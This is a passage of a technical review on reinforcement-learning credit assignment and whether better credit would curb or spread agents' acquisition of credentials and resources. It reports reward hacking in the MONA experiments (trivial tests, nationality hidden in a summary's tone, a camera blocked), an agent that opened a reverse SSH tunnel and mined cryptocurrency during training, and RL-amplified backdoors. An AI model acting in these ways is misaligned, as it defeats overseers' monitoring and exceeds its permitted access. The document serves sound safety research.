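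Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), conditions on the reward itself or on features that predict it. An action's contribution coefficient is

w = h(a | s, reward) / π(a | s) − 1

In the example with pass rates of 70% and 50%, w is +0.346 for opening the file and −0.038 for leaving it closed. The update uses both values after each pass, so every passing attempt, even one that left the file closed, raises the logit for opening it by about 0.035. Failed attempts don't change the logit, so the average over all attempts is 0.018, which matches the correct push of q(1 − q) × 0.2.

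In the main experiment, the agent moved along a one-dimensional track. It could pick up a key at the first step, then collected apples of varying value, and could use the key to reach a treasure 100 steps away. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method with perfect action values. Both earlier hindsight methods did barely better than REINFORCE. Averaged over 30 seeds, COCOA with learned coefficients still needed less data than the other methods.

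COCOA does well here because picking up the key doesn't affect the apples, so their rewards get a coefficient of zero. When one type of apple was worth the same as the treasure, the version that recognised rewards by value alone did noticeably worse. An agent whose only reward is a single test result at the end has no unrelated rewards to ignore, so COCOA would probably help it less than it did in this experiment.

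COCOA's gradient is unbiased if the information it conditions on fully predicts the reward and the coefficients are exact, but learned coefficients can bias the gradient. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) points out that COCOA and counterfactual credit assignment both need a learned model for their counterfactual estimates, whereas the paper's own test for small, enumerable problems needs only counts.

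Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found that COCOA is also noisy because it applies hindsight only to future rewards and credits the immediate reward as REINFORCE does. They tested a choice between two actions whose average rewards differed by 1, with noise of standard deviation 5. Extending hindsight to the immediate reward cut the variance of the gradient from 5.99 to 0.11.

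In another experiment, an agent had to catch a falling fruit, but its moves worked only during the first few steps, and it received random rewards until the end. When only the first 4 of 39 steps mattered and the random rewards were large, the improved hindsight method did well and a standard actor-critic almost entirely failed. With smaller random rewards, the actor-critic was best at nearly every delay. It also did much better than the hindsight method on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with frequent, informative rewards. A setup action at turn 2 of 40 has a similarly long delay to the hardest fruit task, but the noise comes from the agent's later choices rather than from random rewards. The hindsight model also has to be retrained as the policy changes, because the same outcome may indicate different actions under a different policy.

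### Redistributing the return

*RUDDER* (2018) moves the reward to the point where the outcome became more predictable. It trains a recurrent neural network to read an episode and predict the final return at every step. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

credit at step t = (prediction after step t) − (prediction before step t)

At each step before the last, the change in prediction equals a critic's one-step error without discounting. The changes add up to the final prediction minus the first. In the surveying example, an accurate network gives the survey a credit of +0.16 and the useless key file zero.

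If the network learns to recognise the key file before it learns to recognise a survey, these two credits swap, as they do with a critic that has no access to the agent's plan. *RUDDER* acknowledges that prediction errors can create spurious rewards, but argues that a recurrent network's errors tend to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. Only errors that both predictions share cancel this way. If the network changes its prediction at the wrong event, its errors before and after that event differ, so they don't fully cancel.

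The paper reports that RUDDER significantly outperformed other methods on delayed rewards in all its experiments, but that the network has trouble with very long sequences. RUDDER may therefore work poorly on agent episodes of 100,000 tokens.

### Four versions for language-model agents

In 2026, several methods brought these ideas to language models. The main difference between them is where the comparison comes from.

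| Method | What it compares with the actual attempt | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GraphHCA | Success rates before and after the action | Final scores of sampled attempts |
| CCPO | The outcome with one agent removed | A newly sampled outcome |
| HCAPO | How likely the action looks, given success | The model's own probabilities |
| C3 | The outcome with a default action instead | A language model's estimate |

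#### Methods that use sampled outcomes

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids learning a hindsight model. If an action fully determines the next state, the ratio h/π equals the chance of success from the new state divided by the chance from the old one. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as credit. In the example, opening the file raises the chance of success from 0.52 to 0.70, so it gets a credit of +0.30, while leaving the file closed gets −0.04.

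To estimate these chances, GraphHCA pools eight attempts at the same task into a graph and merges identical states. It then passes the final outcomes backwards according to how often the agent took each action, with a discount of 0.95 per step. The graph can help with early actions more than GiGPO does, because other attempts may also have reached the state an action leads to, and averaging their results reduces the effect of later luck. If no other attempt reaches that state or any state after it, the estimate depends on a single outcome.

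With GraphHCA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a 95.7% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 89.5% with GiGPO and 71.1% with GRPO. GraphHCA's calculation took about 0.06% of the training time. When Zhu and colleagues changed only how the graph combines outcomes, valuing each state by the best continuation found instead of the average one, success fell to 90.1%. The average also better matches an action's true effect, which depends on what the agent usually does next.

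The derivation assumes that success depends only on the current state of the environment, regardless of how the agent reached it. This may be a reasonable approximation in these experiments, where the agent's memory holds only its two most recent steps, but it is a poor approximation for an agent that uses its whole history.

Counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO) assigns credit to whole agents. Zhang describes it as crediting single turns, but the formula in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent and keeps the others. In one arrangement, a "Thinker" helps a "Solver", and the Thinker's credit is their joint score minus the Solver's score on a solo attempt. The solo score is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote.

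A single solo attempt is a noisy baseline, though. If the pair passes 70% of the time and the Solver alone passes 50%, the difference between their scores averages the correct 0.20 but has a standard deviation of 0.68. Subtracting the Solver's average score instead would reduce the standard deviation to 0.46. CCPO also doesn't credit each step in the Thinker's output separately, so a useless step shares the credit for a useful one.

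#### Methods that ask a model

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) presents HCAPO, which uses the agent's own model to assign credit to its actions. After a successful attempt, HCAPO adds the outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This step generates no new text, so it takes only about 8% of training time. HCAPO combines the resulting credit with the usual GRPO advantage.

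With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO achieved success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. These results are close to GiGPO's. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%, and GraphHCA later reported the same rate for a model of that size.

However, HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the attempt, while the original formula divides it by the action's own probability before the outcome was known. Suppose the model gives the tokens of an unusual command a typical probability of 0.60 and those of a routine command 0.95, and knowing the outcome changes neither figure. Both commands should get a ratio of 1, but if the average for the attempt is 0.90, HCAPO gives them 0.67 and 1.06. When half of all attempts pass, this part of the credit,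 before rescaling, discourages the unusual command as if it lowered the pass rate by about 20 points.

This should make rare setup actions rarer, whether or not they help, unless the GRPO part of the credit outweighs it. Tan and colleagues report that "redundant" actions became less common during training, but they define an action as redundant if its hindsight probability is 0.9 or less. Training directly rewards high hindsight probability, so the decline doesn't show that the actions were useless. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO ended up taking about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with about 7.8 with GRPO. This is better evidence that HCAPO removes unnecessary steps, although HCAPO's discount also favours short attempts.

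C3, or contextual counterfactual credit assignment, replaces one turn with a default action and subtracts the estimated result from the actual score. According to Zhang, a language model generally estimates that result, without re-running the environment. If the model always estimated 0.55, C3 would be the same as using a baseline of 0.55. Suppose instead that the model treats access keys as usually important and estimates 0.45 for any attempt without them. Opening a useless key file would then get 0.10 more credit every time.

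### Why a model's judgement can't separate luck from cause

A transcript records only what happened after the action the agent took. If an agent reads a settings file and then writes a correct fix, reading the file may have led to the fix, or the agent may have been about to write the same fix anyway. These cases differ in what the agent would have done without reading the file, but they can produce the same transcript. A model that judges the action's contribution from that transcript has to give the same answer in both cases.

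Telling the model that the attempt passed doesn't solve this. By Bayes' rule, the correct change in an action's probability depends on how much the action raises the pass rate, so calculating that change requires already having the effect the model is supposed to estimate. Zhang says similarly that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish luck from causal contribution.

The model can still make a good guess from general knowledge, which may include the fact that a test that connects to a database needs a password. Such guesses could greatly reduce noise on familiar tasks. They are least reliable for setup actions that usually matter but don't in this project. The added text can also change the model's probabilities for reasons unrelated to whether the action caused the outcome, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the text makes the input somewhat unlike what the model usually receives.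 The remedy is to calibrate the guesses against new episodes run from the same restored state.

### When a companion looks like a cause

Sampled outcomes don't guarantee correct credit either. In the surveying example, the agent opens the useless key file only after a survey, so it opens the file in 10% of all attempts but in 13.6% of passing ones. If the hindsight model's input omits the survey, comparing its estimate with the overall rate of 10% gives opening the file an average credit of +0.16.

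GraphHCA produces the same error if it merges states that differ only in whether the agent began with a survey. The chance of success is 44% from the merged state and 60% from the state with the file open, so the useless action gets a credit of ln(0.60/0.44) ≈ +0.31.

A trainer who uses the policy's exact probability with the same hindsight model gets the opposite error. After a survey, the agent opens the file with a probability of 50%, but the model's probability is 13.6%, so the formula gives opening the file an average credit of −1.6. Both probabilities have to use the same information.

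One remedy is to give the hindsight model the policy's probabilities as an input. Meulemans and colleagues do this to help the model track changes in the policy, but it also deals with companions. Among attempts where the policy gave an incidental action a 50% chance, half will have taken it, and so will half of those that passed. This is true whatever led the policy to 50%, so the survey no longer makes the file look useful. Ramesh and colleagues describe a related design in which the model starts from the policy's probabilities and learns only a correction, which should be zero for an incidental action.

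An auditor can use the same fact to test a setup action without training a hindsight model or finishing any new episodes. The auditor takes the attempts that passed, restores each one to the start of turn 2, and has the same policy write that turn again. If opening the file made no difference, the new turns should open it as often as the original ones did. The original key-file example, in which the agent passes 55% of the time, gives these rates:

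| Version | Original second turns in passing attempts | New second turns from the same states |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 12.7% | 10% |
| Unused | 10% | 10% |
| Thorough | 12.7% | 12.7% |

This test can distinguish the needed version from the thorough one, which comparing pass rates couldn't do. With one new turn per attempt, it takes about 1,100 passing attempts for the 2.7-point gap to reach twice its standard error. With many new turns from each state, it takes about 600. As when re-running whole episodes, opposite effects in different states can cancel, and opening the file can get credit for the effect of the reasoning before it.

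## Judging whether better credit would reduce acquisition

If an agent collects passwords or computing power, more accurate credit could make it do so less or more often, and there are good arguments for both. Accurate credit could keep training from reinforcing acquisitive actions that don't help and teach the agent to take the others only when they do. But it could make useful acquisition more common, because training would detect benefits that noise currently hides. There is also a good argument for giving early actions no credit at all for later success, rather than making their credit more accurate.

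### The key file under three kinds of credit

In each version of the key-file example, the agent initially opens the file in 10% of attempts and passes 55% of the time. Opening the file raises the pass rate by 16.7 percentage points in the needed version. It has no effect in the unused version or in the companion version (called "thorough" earlier), where the agent mostly opens the file after a careful start.

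Suppose a developer trains on an equal mix of these three kinds of project with a flawed critic, and credits each action only with the change in the critic's prediction. That prediction depends on whether the key file is open, but not on the kind of project or how the attempt began. Across the mix, attempts pass 65% of the time with the file open and 53.9% with it closed, so opening the file gets 11.1 percentage points of credit in every project.

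The table shows how often the agent opens the file after 100 updates on each version, with the idealized step size of 1. The calculation leaves out chance drift and shared parameters, and it holds the critic's predictions fixed.

| Version | Shared episode score | Flawed critic | Exact credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 69% | 37% | 69% |
| Unused | 10% | 37% | 10% |
| Companion | 37% | 13% | 37% |
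| Average | 39% | 29% | 39% |

The shared score is already correct on average, so its results differ from those of exact credit only by chance. With 16 attempts per update, the rate for the unused file would typically end between 7% and 14% under the shared score and stay at 10% under exact credit. Exact credit doesn't remove the useless habit because it neither raises nor lowers the probability of an action that has no effect.

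Replacing the flawed critic with exact credit would make the agent open more key files overall. Useless openings would fall from 37% to 10% in the version where the keys go unused, but openings would rise from 37% to 69% where the agent needs the keys and from 13% to 37% in the companion version. They would rise because careful starts would receive credit, which the flawed critic did not give them.

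### Limiting acquisition to where it helps

How much an agent acquires in total may matter less than whether its task requires it. Opening a key file is appropriate when a test requires it, but an agent that opens key files everywhere is a security problem. The best argument for accurate credit is that it teaches the agent to distinguish necessary access from unnecessary access.

Suppose opening a useless key file lowers the score by a thirtieth of a point because it uses up a turn. With the shared score and a pass rate near 50%, the agent needs about 2,500 attempts at such projects before this loss can be distinguished from chance. Exact credit discourages the action every time the agent takes it, so the agent can learn much sooner to leave the file closed in these projects, before the habit of opening it spreads from projects where it helps.

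This works only if the network can distinguish the two kinds of project. If a single logit controls the choice in both, and both are equally common, exact credit averages the 16.7-point benefit and the 3.3-point loss to +6.7 points, so opening the file becomes more common in both. Distinguishing them requires a cue, such as a test configuration that mentions an outside service, and the network has to rely on that cue rather than on something easier to recognise.

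Neural networks often rely on the wrong cue even when the reward is correct. OpenAI describes an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Running right helped in every training level, so exact credit would also have reinforced it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of carry-over in 298 small agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

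The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never been trained to pursue. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the other pairs. After the second stage, agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

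A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Training raises an object's value until it reaches a target, say 4, and divides the increase equally between its colour and shape. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the second stage rewards a black cross, the shape already supplies 2 of the required 4. Training splits the remaining 2 equally, so "cross" rises to 3 and "black" gets only 1. "Red" stays at 2 because the second stage doesn't lower it.

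An interest in credentials could persist in the same way. If an agent first trains on tasks where keys help and then on tasks where they make no difference, accurate credit in the second stage does nothing to reduce its interest in keys. The evidence comes from mazes, with one network design and one training run per agent, and Brown and Young didn't compare credit methods. Their model also predicted preferences nearly as well when it ignored the order of the stages, so order mattered less than the total training history. But the results count against assuming that a correct reward in each training task will confine a habit to those tasks.

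### Finding acquisition that pays

Less noise also helps training find acquisitive actions with small or late benefits. In the earlier drift calculation, an action worth one percentage point took about 28,000 attempts to stand out from chance under the shared score. Exact credit gives the right push in every attempt. The average push is no larger, but training is less likely to eliminate the action by chance, and the developer can safely use larger update steps.

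When an action's benefit comes late, the effect of better credit depends more on which method the developer used before. The earlier critic's value estimates did not reflect the keys until turn 30, so opening the file got only a quarter of its credit. A better critic would give it full credit. An accurate hindsight method would also stop penalising the action when the attempt failed for unrelated reasons.

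*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training strengthens useful acquisition. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples first taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an oracle, a tool that an attacker controlled. After this stage, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. After ordinary reinforcement learning, with no change to its data, reward or loss, the success rate rose to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out inputs.

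The attacker could make the oracle always return the right answer, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Because the call had a large true effect on reward, exact credit would also have reinforced it, and no method that only corrects credit errors could have prevented the rise.

The rise is striking because the behaviour was so rare at first. In the single-logit model, about 95% of the updates needed to go from 0.2% to 40% are spent getting to 5%. Bad luck is unlikely to disrupt this slow phase when the oracle is reliable, which may be why ordinary training was enough. Better credit should matter more for acquisition with smaller or less certain benefits, but the backdoor study didn't compare credit methods.

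The oracle's answers also left lasting biases, such as preferences for particular brands, which appeared even when the trained model called no tools. More accurate credit might help if mentioning a brand doesn't affect the score and the model chooses separately whether to mention it, because that choice should then get no credit. But if the model learns to copy the oracle's answer as a whole, training reinforces the brand mention along with the rest of the answer. Detection was also poor, since only 4.5% of the cases that AI auditors flagged were real, even after the experimenters refined the auditors' instructions.

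Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever doing so earns more reward on average, even after penalties. Suppose a rule forbids opening the key file the agent needs, and a monitor catches one opening in ten. A penalty of 1 reduces the expected benefit of opening the file from 0.167 reward to 0.067, so accurate credit still reinforces the violation. A penalty of 2 makes the net effect −0.033, so accurate credit discourages it. More accurate credit makes the agent's behaviour follow the reward more closely, even where the reward differs from what the developer intended.

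### Withholding later reward from early actions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets something up early so that it can earn undeserved reward later. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action to maximize

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful the action is likely to be without seeing what follows. Ordinary training would also count the rewards the agent earns at later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the agent's incentive to influence those later rewards, although it still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

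Both methods in the comparison used the same rewards and approval at each step. They differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The experimenters ran ten seeds for each method. To leave room for improvement, they had told the agent to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it explored.

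In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the application greatly reduced this agent's score but left the MONA agent's score unchanged. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

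The experimenters also accidentally ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. So the experiment is good evidence that later reward encouraged the agent to pass the information on, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide it.

The third experiment used longer episodes in a simple grid world. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by using one to block the camera. With accurate approval, agents that planned only one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. Agents with a longer planning horizon learned to block the camera. When approval was less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some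 horizons still gave good performance without blocking the camera.

Another test bears on whether accurate credit is enough. Instead of asking an overseer to approve each summary, the experimenters let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan application and used the result as the approval. This resembles the sampled continuations in VinePPO. The hack came back because the frozen model also responded to the summary's tone and made more profitable decisions. Better estimates of an early action's consequences will still reinforce a harmful setup if those consequences score well.

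In the version of the key-file example where the tests require the keys, MONA's effect would depend on the overseer. If the overseer rates opening the file and leaving it closed equally, the agent keeps opening it in 10% of attempts and passing 55% of the time. After 100 updates of ordinary training, it would open the file in 69% of attempts and pass 65% of the time, so withholding credit lowers the pass rate by about 10 points. If the overseer understands that the tests require the keys and approves of opening the file for that reason, the agent can learn to open it and most of that gap disappears. But an overseer who approves of collecting credentials in general would encourage the agent to collect them even when a task doesn't require them.

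Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less reward almost by definition. For example, an overseer would have had no reason to approve a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. The researchers recommend against using MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring sufficient. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take only one step. An agent that reads the keys and uses them in a single script could still get the full reward for that step.

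MONA has the most direct experimental support of the three approaches because its experiments changed only how far back rewards were credited. But the language-model episodes had just two steps, and the agents set up easier tests and hidden signals rather than gaining access or resources.

### Tunnels and mining during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, an open 30-billion-parameter agent, describes the best-known case of unrequested acquisition during agent training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the developers to suspicious traffic from their training servers. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

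The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack. When the alerts recurred across several runs, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. In the most serious case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer get past the firewall. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

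The developers state that no prompt asked for these actions and that the tasks didn't require them. They describe the actions as side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning. However, they don't report these episodes' scores or how often such actions occurred over the course of training, so their account doesn't establish that reward reinforced the actions. The alerts came intermittently, with no clear pattern over time. Steady reinforcement would normally make the actions more frequent within a run, but irregular alerts from several runs could easily obscure that trend.

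The two actions also need different explanations. It is hard to see how mining could help an agent pass software tests, so its true effect on success was probably zero or negative. A tunnel or a search of the internal network might sometimes have reached a package or file that the sandbox blocked, so these actions could have made success more likely even if the task didn't require them. The developers could check whether each action helped by re-running episodes from just before each incident, with the outside connection simulated.

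In response, the developers created tasks with hidden security problems and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour. *Let It Flow* also introduces a training algorithm, IPA, that treats everything from one tool call to the next as a chunk and discounts the final reward for earlier chunks. This weakens the incentive for early acquisition but, unlike MONA, doesn't remove it. The developers don't specify whether they were using IPA during the incidents, so the incidents are not evidence about its effect.

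IPA also restarts attempts from points along a successful example and looks for chunks that sharply change the chance of success, which could strengthen early acquisition. On one hard task, ordinary sampling produced only failures, but the agent learned to solve the whole task when training restarted it near the end and gradually moved the starting point back. If the decisive chunk had obtained a password, the same procedure would have taught the agent to obtain it.

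### Instrumental behaviour before and after training

If reinforcement learning generally encouraged acquisition, models should show more of it after training than before. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this with checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3. They measured instrumental behaviour, which includes acquiring resources, deceiving people, and resisting oversight or shutdown. This behaviour appeared in 25.0% of cases before reinforcement learning, 46.1% around update 200, and 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% before training to 22.4% after it.

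All five percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 76. If the test had 76 cases, the fall from 46.1% to 11.8% is far too large to be chance. The evidence that training left the models less inclined to this behaviour is weaker, because the difference between the start and the end is about 13 points in both models, or roughly two standard errors. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown the temporary rise.

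These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always increases acquisition. So does vigji's null result for reward-seeking in Olmo 3. But the effect should depend on what the training tasks reward. In the backdoor experiment, acquiring information was well rewarded and became much more common. If acquisition rarely helps in a model's training tasks, better credit will have little to strengthen. The overall rate of instrumental behaviour also combines several traits, so it could fall while the acquisition of access rose.

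### An experiment that would decide

The evidence that training strengthens acquisition when acquisition raises reward is better than the evidence that accurate credit would limit it to those cases. No published experiment appears to have changed only the credit method and measured how much access or how many resources the agents acquired. MONA comes closest, but it varies whether early actions get credit for later reward, not how accurate that credit is.

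A suitable experiment would train agents to repair software in a sandbox that the experimenter can restore, with simulated services so that no key works outside it. Each task would let the agent gain access or resources, such as a key file, an administrator login or extra computing time. The experimenter would design the tasks so that this acquisition raises the pass rate by about 17 points in some, by 3 points in others, and not at all in the rest. In some of the tasks where it has no effect, agents would tend to make the acquisition after a good start.

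The experimenter would compare five training methods:

- the shared episode score
- the shared episode score with larger batches, to reduce noise without changing the credit rule
- a learned critic with λ below 1
- credit for the setup action from episodes re-run from the same state, with the shared score for everything else
- approval alone for the setup action, as in MONA, with the shared score for everything else

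Every run would use the same starting model, tasks, rewards and number of updates. A constant length divisor and a single update per batch would keep length and clipping from affecting the result. Re-running episodes only for the setup action limits the extra compute. With 16 continuations from each branch, the measured effect of one choice has a standard error of about 0.18. Under the shared score, the error from later luck is about 0.5. Averaging over tasks with the same designed effect would reduce the error further.

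After training, the experimenter would measure how often agents acquire things in new tasks of the same kinds. A second set of tasks would offer unfamiliar kinds of access that are useless or forbidden by the instructions. The experimenter should compare the methods at equal pass rates as well as at equal numbers of updates, because a more capable agent can make better use of what it acquires. If runs with different seeds vary by about 0.42 logits, as in the earlier drift calculation, 11 runs per method should usually be enough to detect a difference of half a logit, such as 10% against 15.5%.

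If accurate credit limits acquisition to tasks where it helps, agents trained with re-run episodes should acquire less than shared-score agents where acquisition is useless, but no less where it helps. If accurate credit mainly reveals benefits that noise had hidden, the actions worth 3 points should spread the most, and the agents should also seek more of the unfamiliar kinds of access. If noise is the whole explanation, larger batches would produce the same changes. For agents trained on approval alone, the important figure is how much success they lose on tasks that need the keys, relative to how much their acquisition falls on other tasks. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures could help explain any difference between the methods, particularly if an action spreads in tasks where its own credit is zero.
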